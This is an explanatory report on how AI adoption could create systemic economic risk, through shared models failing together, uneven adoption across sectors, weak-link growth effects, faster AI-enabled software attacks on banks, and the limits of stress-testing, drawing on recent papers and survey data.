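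An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire the one outstanding candidate in a pool, and chance decides which firm picks first. A firm using its own judgement recognises the candidate 60% of the time. An algorithm does so 80% of the time, but if both firms use it, they both miss the candidate whenever it does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

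| | Other firm uses own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses own judgement | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% if neither had adopted it. The chance that either firm hires the candidate falls from 84% to 80%, because the second firm no longer evaluates the candidate independently. Neither firm has made a mistake, and a regulator checking one firm at a time would approve of the switch.

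Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against many of their critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), which focuses on hiring. The most common worry there is that a person whom the shared algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs doesn't change. If firms hire in turn, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless whether the firms share one algorithm (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use two (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings).

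Hedden and Raghavan also argue that using many algorithms doesn't guarantee fairer results for groups. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are to all be biased against it, but a person can miss out under ninety algorithms without coming last on any of them. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find and fix. They do accept that several algorithms of equal quality pool more knowledge than one does and explore more unusual candidates. One system combining all the algorithms could do at least as well, though they are unsure whether building it is practical.

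The argument about jobs doesn't transfer well to safety. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, so the number of jobs filled stays the same, but nobody else gains the service lost when an AI fault stops payments. The ten-sector example is still similar in that sharing a cause didn't change the expected number of failures. Hedden and Raghavan's conclusion would apply to it if harm simply added up, but simultaneous failures often do more damage than separate ones.

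Their combined system would help with errors of judgement, because its component algorithms could outvote one another. It would do little about a CrowdStrike-style fault, since everyone would still depend on whoever maintains it. Their point about finding and fixing problems still applies, though, since one repair to a shared model can reach everyone who uses it.

### Making models fail separately

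Several firms that have to train models on the same data might still be able to make the models fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for models that give yes-or-no answers. Ideally, each model would be trained on its own independent data. Then, if each model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular loan applicant, the chance that three models all reject that person is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

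When several models are trained on the same dataset, their chance of failing together depends on why they fail. If an unlucky random choice during training caused the error, training again on the same data may give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues show that for learning methods with a certain kind of stability, repeated training reduces the chance of a joint failure exponentially. But if the data contain no one like the applicant, every model trained on them may fail in the same way. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to some group. A dataset of 1,000 people misses the group entirely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Getting that below 1% takes a dataset of about 4,600 people, however many models are trained on it.

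This suggests that an assessor should ask suppliers what data their models share, as well as who made them. The theorems cover simple classifiers, though, and don't extend to large language models or to a supplier's faulty update.

Organisations can face the same problem internally. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse" among the ways a company's AI agents can fail, because agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An agent that checks another's work may therefore miss the other's errors. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm.

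### A fragility index for AI financial advice

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings by forming opinions, checking risks and placing trades. The agents follow programmed rules, and Kohli took the 0.48 correlation between their opinions from Ross and colleagues, so the simulation doesn't independently confirm that figure.

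Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers a very large group of such agents amounts to:

effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

H measures the concentration of suppliers and is the sum of their squared market shares. It is 1 with a single supplier and near 0 with very many small ones. h is the share of an agent's opinion that comes from the client's personal circumstances, which Kohli assumed to be 0.4. With ρ = 0.48, the result is about 2.0 for consumer chatbots in September 2026 (H = 0.66) and 2.7 for business use (H = 0.28). Because of the risk floor, it is only 3.5 even with countless tiny suppliers.

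In Kohli's simulations of a market where AI agents trade shares, crashes were not worse when the AI suppliers were more concentrated. Agents with the same opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The large market-wide falls happened because the agents' automatic safety rules, which sell when prices become volatile or a client's losses pass 15%, all reacted to the same event. Kohli's measure of large losses barely changed (+0.2%) when ten equal suppliers replaced the concentrated market. It fell by 63% when the agents used different settings for their rules, spread trades over five days and limited their trading in a crisis.

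Kohli simulated a market in which a single supplier gave agents falsely pessimistic opinions for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% if the supplier served 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false information reached every supplier, the fall was about the same however agents were divided among suppliers, at 1.22% with one dominant supplier and 1.28% with ten equal ones. Using several suppliers therefore limits the damage from a fault at one of them, but not from bad information that all of them receive.

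Kohli also proposed a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing individual accounts:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s ÷ (1 − κ)

Y measures how strongly trading moves prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the day-to-day variation in the AI agents' net buying, as a share of daily trading. κ measures feedback, the extent to which a fall in prices causes selling that pushes prices down further. For example, if Y is 1, σ is 1%, s is 4% and κ is 0.2, the index is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25. If the agents' trading varies four times as much, the index doubles to 50.

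Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies, using the first two and a half years of each to predict large losses in the next two and a half. In the 80 economies not used for fitting, the index explained 56% of the variation in losses, while the correlation of opinions explained 12% and supplier concentration explained none. Leaving out the feedback term made no difference, so that term has yet to prove useful.

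The index did well, but in economies built on its own assumptions about prices. A real test would require data on what AI agents buy and sell, and Kohli notes that such data do not yet exist at scale. The lesson about safety rules probably applies more widely than the numbers, since Waymo's remote checks caused the same kind of trouble during the San Francisco blackout.

Two attempts to find the effect in real financial data are less convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024, and estimated that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. Its amplification factor is 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r combines the share of investors using AI, how alike their signals are, and how strongly predictions feed back into prices. The paper puts r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives factors of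 about 1.18 to 1.54. But Meng and Chen inferred that about 70% of investors use AI from how much more similar portfolios had become. Portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds, so the estimate partly assumes the effect it is meant to measure.

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 institutions between 2018 and 2025 and concluded that American banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled". Kikuchi based this on the finding that when some banks mention generative AI in their official filings, banks of similar size tend to earn higher profits. But Kikuchi had no record of which models or suppliers the banks used. Their profits could rise together because the banks learn from each other or face the same economy, and neither would mean that their AI systems will fail together.

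### Which sectors share which models?

Published market-share figures mostly describe the whole economy. Kohli cites StatCounter data in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and Menlo Ventures data from December 2025 in which three providers received 88% of business spending on access to AI models. ESRB notes that thousands of companies use models that trace back to a very small number of providers. None of this shows whether hospitals and banks depend on the same provider, and the gap may be hard to fill because AISI judges that reliable data on AI use by sector do not exist.

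National market shares can't replace the missing data. Suppose two suppliers each have half the market. If every hospital uses one supplier and every bank uses the other, a fault at the first stops all the hospitals and none of the banks. If each sector is split evenly between the suppliers, the market shares are the same, but the fault stops half of each sector. The even split is probably safer, because working hospitals can take patients from those that are down, but it means one fault disrupts both sectors at once.

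To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs a table with a row for each sector, a column for each model, and in each cell the share of that sector's work that the model does. Filling it in would be difficult, because a clinic that buys a note-taking program may not know which model the program runs on. Similarly, Kohli suspects that consumer chatbot use is more concentrated than the usage figures indicate, because several products run on the same underlying model. The table would also need columns for things that aren't models, such as cloud providers and security software.

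### Does the evidence from finance carry over?

The mathematics of the risk floor applies anywhere, but the value of 0.010 was measured in one set of trading scenarios. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether other fields show the same pattern.

Their breakdown of the correlation gives some idea of what might carry over. They divide the leftover variance into a part shared by models of the same family, a part due to circumstances all agents share, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the total. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have 0.2. Averaging over many agents from one family can't reduce the variance below 50% of a single agent's. Using many families lowers that floor to the 20% that comes from shared circumstances.

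The main circumstance the agents shared in the simulated market was an identical starting portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Banks and hospitals don't share a starting portfolio or read the same news before each decision. AI systems in a bank and a hospital are therefore probably less correlated than two of the simulated traders, although a fault in a shared model would still affect both.

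Feedback between users is also stronger in markets than in medical imaging. Every trader affects the price all the others see, so a shared mistake can build on itself within minutes, whereas misreading one X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. Electricity use may be closer to trading. If many homes and factories let similar AI systems decide when to use power, and the systems all pick the same cheap hour, demand in that hour jumps.

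Ross and colleagues apply their framework to health care in an example they have not tested. Hospitals use AI to claim as much money as possible, and insurers use AI to refuse as many claims as possible. If the hospitals' systems all tend to read ambiguous billing rules generously, claims rise everywhere at once. The insurers' systems then learn to refuse more, and patients with valid claims may suffer.

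## Does scaling AI faster in some sectors than in others cause instability?

If only the hospitals in that billing example adopted AI, insurers still checking by hand would soon receive more claims than their staff could read. They would have to pay doubtful claims or keep patients waiting. Every AI system could be working as intended, so no sector's own safety record would show the cause.

People make two claims about uneven scaling. One is that it slows economic growth because lagging sectors hold the others back. The other is that it makes the economy fragile, so that a fault or surge in one place does damage far out of proportion to its size. An economy can grow slowly and still be stable, so evidence of slower growth is not evidence of fragility.

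### How uneven adoption is

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes publishers and software firms, said yes in the survey that closed on May 3. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 19.8% across all businesses.

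Statistics Canada and the UK's Office for National Statistics report a similar order, with information businesses at the top and farming and construction well behind.

| | A leading sector | A lagging sector | What the survey counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2026 | Information, 39.7% | Retail, about 14% | Any use in the past two weeks |
| Canada, second quarter of 2026 | Information and culture, 42.3% | Farming, forestry and fishing, 4.5% | Use in producing goods or services over the past year |
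| United Kingdom | Information and communication, 58% | Construction, 13% | Use by businesses with 10 or more staff |

The surveys used different questions and covered different businesses, so only the gap within each row is informative. The British 58% doesn't mean that British information firms are ahead of American ones.

More recent American figures are higher. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of businesses now use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Health care is close to the average, at 25.3% in the two weeks to November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Within health care, nursing homes and other residential care use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. AI use can vary as much within a sector as between sectors.

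It is hard to tell whether the gaps are widening. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in the information or finance sectors between December and May. It also changed its question twice within a year. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which gave much lower figures. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the first survey with the new wording, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, but small movements in this autumn's figures are weak evidence of a real change in AI use.

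### What adoption rates leave out

A business that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot and a business that lets agents approve loans would both answer yes if asked whether they use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used extra questions that the Census Bureau asked last winter to study how firms use it. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, and distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. In 66% of firms, AI only helped people with their tasks and did not replace any.

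This is reassuring about safety, because a failure in marketing rarely interrupts supplies. But the survey relies on what managers know, and they may not know about AI built into software their business bought. Only about a tenth of the businesses surveyed replied.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an AI adoption rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because larger firms are more likely to adopt AI. The 32% figure is the better guide to how much of the economy a fault could reach.

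Firms that adopt AI may still use it little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Data on how autonomously AI operates are also missing. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 84% of businesses using AI had people contribute to or check its output at least to some extent. That figure doesn't show how carefully people checked the output, or which business functions had no human checks.

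A sector where fewer firms use AI can still have a larger share of its work done by AI without a person's approval. In one hypothetical sector, 40% of firms use AI, it does 5% of their work, and a tenth of that work goes ahead without a person's approval. The unsupervised share of the sector's work is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2%. In a second sector, only 14% of firms use AI, but it does 20% of their work, and half of that is unsupervised. The unsupervised share there is 0.14 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.4%, seven times that of the first sector.

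The adoption figure also depends on which population is counted. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure of 19.8% with the 55.9% of American businesses on one payments platform that bought an AI product in September, and with nearly nine in ten respondents to a global McKinsey survey. Each figure may be right for its own population, but none measures exposure in the way a safety rate requires.

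### Unbalanced innovation and growth

Long before current AI systems, economists noticed that computers had improved very quickly after the 1970s while overall productivity grew slowly. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, propose that this imbalance partly caused the slow growth. For example, a carmaker with better engine software and sensors cannot build a much better car unless batteries, drivetrains and tyres improve as well. Batteries become a bottleneck only because the other parts have improved faster.

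To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues studied 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. They measured each industry's total factor productivity (TFP), which is its output relative to the labour, machines and materials it uses. They then related each industry's TFP growth to the average TFP growth of its suppliers and to the variance of that growth across suppliers. If two suppliers' TFP grows by 1% and 3% a year, the average is 2%. If it instead grows by 0.6% and 3.4%, the average is the same but the variance is about twice as large.

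Doubling the variance in total factor productivity (TFP) growth among an industry's suppliers was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points slower in the industry itself. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007. In their 2023 draft, they put this hypothetical growth rate above that of the two previous decades, but in the 2024 version they say only that it would have been close.

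A correlation like this could arise because the same event affects suppliers and customers together. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule that out by using technological trends in other countries to predict the variance among suppliers, and got very similar results. They also found that the variance at the time predicted an industry's growth, while later variance did not. In patent records, too, firms that drew on unevenly advancing fields of research patented less.

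Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the main productivity dataset in "Bottlenecks" looks very different from other datasets. When they corrected some anomalies in it, the finding that imbalance among suppliers harms growth became, if anything, stronger. But when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, imbalance appeared, if anything, to help growth. They call the harm from unbalanced innovation "an intriguing conjecture" rather than a proven fact.

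Neither dataset is conclusive. A broad industry averages fast and slow suppliers together, which hides some of the imbalance, just as broad sectors hide the difference between a clearing house and a stockbroker. A detailed dataset with odd properties can show a pattern that isn't there. The main evidence also stops in 2007. It is reason to take seriously the idea that rapid AI progress in a few sectors could be worth less than it looks, but it isn't enough to estimate the loss.

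### Weak links and the speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti ask a related question about tasks instead of industries. Their model rests on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which is low when more of one task cannot make up for less of another. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

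When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose producing medicines consisted of two equally weighted tasks, designing drugs and testing them on patients. If σ were 0.5 and AI made design infinitely fast while testing stayed the same, output would only double. Any further increase would have to come from faster testing.

Jones and Tonetti used this model to account for American growth since 1950. Productivity rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster in tasks done by machines than in tasks done by people, so most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks to machines. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated in each year, a shaky step that they themselves call "heroic".

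They forecast that if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves as the computer industry has, growth will accelerate without limit, but not until about 2060. In both cases growth keeps speeding up, but it explodes only once the last weak links are gone.

Critics think Jones and Tonetti's model underrates how much AI will automate. Bayesian Investor, a blog on economics and technology, expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. On that view, growth would be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blog also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) adds that the model applies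 new ideas to all tasks in the same way, although firms have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever task is holding them back, and that it doesn't separately account for AI that improves AI.

These objections have force. Bayesian Investor cites the increasingly long tasks that AI systems can complete, and this evidence supports the forecast for office work, but extending the forecast to nursing or rewiring a house is still a guess about robots. The disagreement is mostly about how soon the weak links will disappear, with little dispute about their effects until then. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in areas such as energy rather than in human labour.

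Faster automation would help stability by shortening the period in which fast and slow tasks have to work together. It would also harm stability by widening the gap between them during that period and giving the slow side less time to adjust.

Slow growth could also cause instability through the stock market, if investors have already paid for growth that weak links delay. The Bank of England's financial stability report estimated that a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could cut British output by up to 2.2%, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, which cites Politico. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, listed slower adoption of AI by businesses than investors expect as one of the dangers. AI-related companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. If enough retailers and builders ignore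 AI, investors who bet on its adoption lose money, even though no single firm's choice is dangerous.

### Why a small task can do large damage

The fragility claim needs a separate argument, which starts from Hulten's theorem (Charles Hulten, 1978). In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that change multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of national income. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs, a 10% fall in its productivity should reduce total output by about 0.2%.

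The theorem is convenient, because an assessor could rank every use of AI by its share of spending and ignore the small ones. But it holds only for small changes. Take the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5 and split the economy into one task that is 2% of costs and everything else. Write T for the output of the small task and R for the output of the rest, both starting at 1, and hold the people and machines in each part fixed. The formula becomes

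1/Y = 0.98/R + 0.02/T

If AI makes the small task infinitely productive, 0.02/T disappears and Y rises to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. If a fault instead cuts the task's productivity by 90%, T falls to 0.1, 0.02/T rises to 0.2, and Y falls to 1/1.18 = 0.85, a loss of about 15%. Hulten's theorem, applied to the same large change, gives Y = 0.1^0.02 = 0.955, a loss of about 4.5%.

The table adds a case in which people and machines can move freely between the task and the rest of the economy.

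| Productivity of the small task | Hulten's theorem | Weak links, nobody can move | Weak links, everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | No limit | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Ten times higher | +4.7% | +1.8% | +2.8% |
| 10% lower | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 50% lower | −1.4% | −2.0% | −1.6% |
| 90% lower | −4.5% | −15% | −8.1% |
| 99% lower | −8.8% | −66% | −28% |

The three methods agree for a 10% loss, so years of ordinary faults would give no reason to doubt the theorem. Their results differ when the task nearly stops. After a 90% fall, moving people to the broken task raises its share of resources from 2% to 6% and roughly halves the loss. Moving people takes months in most trades, and an AI outage may last a day, so the column that assumes nobody can move is probably the better guide to a sudden failure.

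*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes. In its calibrated model of the American economy, bad shocks to an industry reduce output more than the theorem implies, and good ones raise it less. Allowing for this almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil is a good parallel for AI services because spending on it was modest and little could replace it quickly.

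The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.2, the value that Jones and Tonetti use according to Bayesian Investor, a 90% fall in the small task's productivity would cut output by 73% if nobody could move, and infinite productivity would raise it by only 0.5%. At 0.9, the loss would be about 5%, close to Hulten's figure. Nobody has measured σ for the first day of an AI failure. Jones and Tonetti fit theirs to decades of growth, when firms have far more time to find substitutes.

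Uneven scaling makes Hulten's theorem less accurate because it shrinks the cost share of the tasks that AI improves. Suppose AI makes a task that accounts for 2% of costs ten times more productive. Output rises by 1.8%, and the task's share of costs falls to 0.2%, so it looks unimportant. Then the AI fails. If the staff who used to do the task are still there, output returns to where it started, a loss of 1.8%. If they have gone and the firm can do the task at only a tenth of its original productivity, output falls by 17% from its new level. For this second case, Hulten's theorem, using the new cost share, would predict a fall of about 0.9%.

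The automation would still benefit the firm on average unless the AI is down for more than about a tenth of the time, because the firm gains 1.8% on each good day and ends up 15% below its starting point on each bad one. A manager who looks at averages would therefore dismiss the staff, and would ignore the customers and other firms that bear most of the loss.

In the weak-link model, each extra simultaneous failure adds less to the total loss than the one before, because some of the output it would have blocked has already stopped. If a second task of the same size fails on the same day, the loss rises from 15% to 26%, and a third failure brings it to 35%. This should make an assessor less worried about simultaneous failures. In the ten-sector example, by contrast, harm grew as the square of the number of failures. Lost output behaves more like the weak-link model, but harm to people may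 grow more like the square, since a patient with no ambulance and no nearby hospital has lost both chances of treatment.

Attackers can choose which tasks to target, whereas faults strike more or less at random. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links therefore delay the benefits of AI and may hasten its harms. Raising output requires automating nearly all of the links, while doing damage takes only one. In Jones's example, a criminal uses an AI that writes software better than any person to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The argument seems right about the direction of these effects. How soon the harm would come depends on how well defenders of the targeted links use the same tools, which Jones's growth model does not include.

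### When a fast sector overloads a slow one

A fast sector can also cause trouble when nothing in it has failed, by producing more than a slower one can handle. For example, arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before journals review them, relies on people to screen submissions. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would no longer take review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and the moderators were receiving too many.

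The rule passes much of the work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers also have limited time, and it doesn't cover ordinary research papers. A limit on how many papers each person may submit would not stop the total from growing as more people submit. It would also treat a careful scientist with three good papers like someone who generated three bad ones in an afternoon.

Nobody was hurt, and some of the extra papers are surely good science that AI helped to finish, but screening papers is a kind of safety check. If, for illustration, submissions doubled in two years while arXiv added 10% a year to its moderators, each moderator would face 2 ÷ 1.21 = 1.65 times as many papers and have 40% less time for each one. The screening would then catch less. Safety tests by Anthropic or any other developer could not reveal this, because the weakness is in the moderators' workload.

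The same problem is more dangerous in software security. In July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of the EU's largest banks. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, she warned that new AI models can find software flaws and produce working attacks at an unprecedented pace, leaving much less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The banks had until the end of October to present plans for strengthening their own systems, assessing their technology suppliers and recovering from attacks.

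Whether a bank can repair a flaw before attackers exploit it matters more than how many flaws it has. Suppose a bank takes 20 days to install a repair, and attackers take 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. The bank then finishes ten days before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed from day 2 to day 20 after every announcement, although nothing inside the bank has changed.

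The number of reported flaws adds to the problem once the repair staff can't keep up, as Waymo's remote staff couldn't. If engineers can repair 50 flaws a month and AI raises the number reported each month from 40 to 80, the backlog reaches 360 after a year. A newly reported flaw would then wait about seven months if flaws were repaired in the order they were reported. Repairing the most dangerous flaws first would help a great deal if the engineers can tell which those are.

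AI can both find flaws and write repairs, so repair need not stay slow. Testing and installing the repairs would then become the bottleneck. A bank that installs every repair within hours gives attackers less time to exploit flaws, but it is also more exposed to faulty updates like CrowdStrike's, which was itself a security measure.

Banks face no direct penalty for ignoring the ECB's letter, though the ECB intends to compare their plans and track how they carry them out. On the day of the letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, called advanced AI models a new source of systemic risk. It was most concerned about an attack spreading through payment, clearing and settlement systems. Like the 2% task, these systems make up a very small share of the economy by cost, but nearly everything else depends on them.

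Banks at least have large security teams and a supervisor who asks for plans. Attackers who can exploit flaws faster gain most where repairs take longest, probably in sectors with few security staff. Some of those sectors adopt AI slowly, but a small clinic that uses no AI can still be harmed by someone else's.

### Are slow sectors a buffer?

Uneven adoption could also protect the economy. A sector that has not adopted AI cannot have an AI failure of its own, and it still employs people who know how to do the work. The CrowdStrike outage, for instance, cost manufacturers very little. Pushing every sector to adopt AI at the same pace would remove this protection and could spread a fault further and faster. In the three-sector example, finance suffered more from a computing fault once it relied more on AI.

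Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "even" means, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are two equally important sectors in the weak-link model with σ = 0.5, and a fault in a shared AI model stops all AI-dependent work for a day.

| Share of work that depends on the shared model | Loss of total output |
|---|---|
| 40% in one sector, none in the other | 25% |
| 20% in each | 20% |
| 40% in each | 40% |

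For the same total amount of AI, spreading it evenly does slightly less damage, because the two sectors need each other and a deep cut in one wastes the other's output. But sectors usually become even when the slow one catches up, which moves the economy from the first row of the table to the last and raises the loss from 25% to 40%. The sceptic is therefore right about catching up, but the loss grows because the economy relies more on one model in total, not because the sectors are even.

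Sectors that adopt AI slowly also offer limited protection, because one sector can seldom do another's work. A builder who has never used AI cannot clear payments for a bank. The useful buffers are mostly within sectors. For example, a hospital with paper records can admit patients when a neighbouring hospital's systems fail. Differences in adoption between nursing homes and doctors' offices, or between small and large banks, are therefore as relevant as the gaps between sectors in the Census figures.

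Such buffers also wear out, and American businesses are adopting AI faster than they planned. Lichtenberg reports that their use of it is now 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier. A clinic that adopts AI this year may still have staff who can work without it next year, but far fewer in five years. Keeping some staff in practice costs money all the time but helps only when the AI fails. Few firms will do this voluntarily if their competitors don't, for the same reason that both employers in the hiring example bought the algorithm.

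A sector that adopts AI slowly is still exposed to surges caused by faster adoption elsewhere. arXiv's moderators did not choose to receive more papers, and a clinic with old software cannot opt out of faster attacks. A slow sector can absorb a fault in a fast one only if it can do without what the fast one supplies, and it becomes a bottleneck if it has to check or repair what the fast one produces. Regulators, auditors, courts and security teams do this checking. If they adopt AI more slowly than the firms they oversee, a table of adoption by industry will not show the gap that matters most for safety. Job losses in fast sectors could also reduce demand in slow ones, even without any faults or surges.

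## Can the whole economy be stress-tested for rapid AI adoption?

A stress test assumes that a disaster happens, so a government could in principle test a whole economy without knowing how likely an AI failure is. But central banks developed the method for lenders, and it relies on information that few other sectors produce.

### How a bank stress test works

In a bank stress test, the supervisor starts with a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles. Each bank lists its exposures, meaning the loans and investments that could lose value, and estimates its initial losses. A good test also adds feedback, meaning the further losses that banks cause each other by reacting. Finally, the supervisor compares each bank's remaining capital with a pass mark. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

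In an invented example, a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of loans, with £60 billion in mortgages and £40 billion in business loans. The scenario causes first losses of 2% on the mortgages and 8% on the business loans, or £4.4 billion in total. That leaves £9.6 billion of capital, or 9.6% of the original loans, so the bank passes a test with a pass mark of 8.5%. But if every bank then cuts its lending, the reaction that Crockett warned about, this bank might lose another £1.5 billion. Its capital would then fall to 8.1%, below the pass mark.

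Real tests also count the bank's income and weight its loans by risk. In the UK's 2025 test, the seven largest lenders were strong enough to keep lending through a severe shock, according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*. The Bank of England then cut the capital it asks of banks from 14% to 13% of their risk-weighted assets.

Testing banks one at a time captures feedback poorly, so the Bank of England has begun to run "system-wide exploratory scenarios" that also include asset managers and investors. The second, now under way, covers private markets. Its scenario is a deep global recession that includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

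An AI stress test of the whole economy would need an equivalent of each step in a bank stress test. Writing a scenario is easy. The exposures would have to come from a table showing which sectors rely on which models, and nobody has one. The inoperability model can supply some of the feedback, but its weaknesses would carry over. Setting the pass mark is perhaps the hardest step. A pass mark works in banking only because capital can cover any kind of loss. Spare hospital beds can't make up for a lack of electricity, so an economy would need several pass marks, and someone would have to choose them.

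### Reading systemic risk from share prices

Economists can also estimate systemic risk from market data. CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised, builds on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say in one week out of a hundred. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one particular bank is in distress. The bank's contribution to systemic risk is the difference that its distress makes:

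ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (bank in distress) − CoVaR (bank in its ordinary state)

If the financial system's one-in-a-hundred weekly loss is 6% when a bank is in distress and 4% when it isn't, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 2 percentage points. The inputs are mostly share prices and company accounts. The result doesn't show why the bank and the system fell together, which could be because of contagion or a common exposure.

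SRISK, by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe market crash, often set at a 40% fall over six months:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)W

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of that value the shares would lose in the crash, and k is the minimum ratio of capital to assets, usually 8%. Suppose a bank has €500 billion of debt and shares worth €50 billion. Today it has €6 billion more capital than it needs. If its shares lost 60% of their value in the crash, it would be short by 40 − 0.92 × 0.4 × 50 = €21.6 billion.

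Neither measure has an equivalent for AI use outside finance. Most hospitals, water companies and ambulance services have no share price. Where a price exists, it reflects what owners expect to lose, and a power company's shareholders lose far less in a blackout than its customers do. CoVaR also needs data on past distress, and serious AI failures are still rare. SRISK needs an agreed minimum buffer. The equivalent for a hospital might be the number of patients it can treat in a day without its AI, compared with the number it must treat, but no market produces either figure.

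### The European map of AI and systemic risk

The fullest qualitative account comes from the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (the same title as Meng and Chen's paper), Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) set features of AI against five sources of systemic risk in finance:

- liquidity mismatch, where a bank owes money at short notice but has lent it for years
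- common exposures
- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutes for a vital firm or service
- leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money

The committee ranked eleven existing features of AI by importance.

| Rank | Feature of AI | How it could add to systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard to monitor | Users and authorities can't oversee complex systems well |
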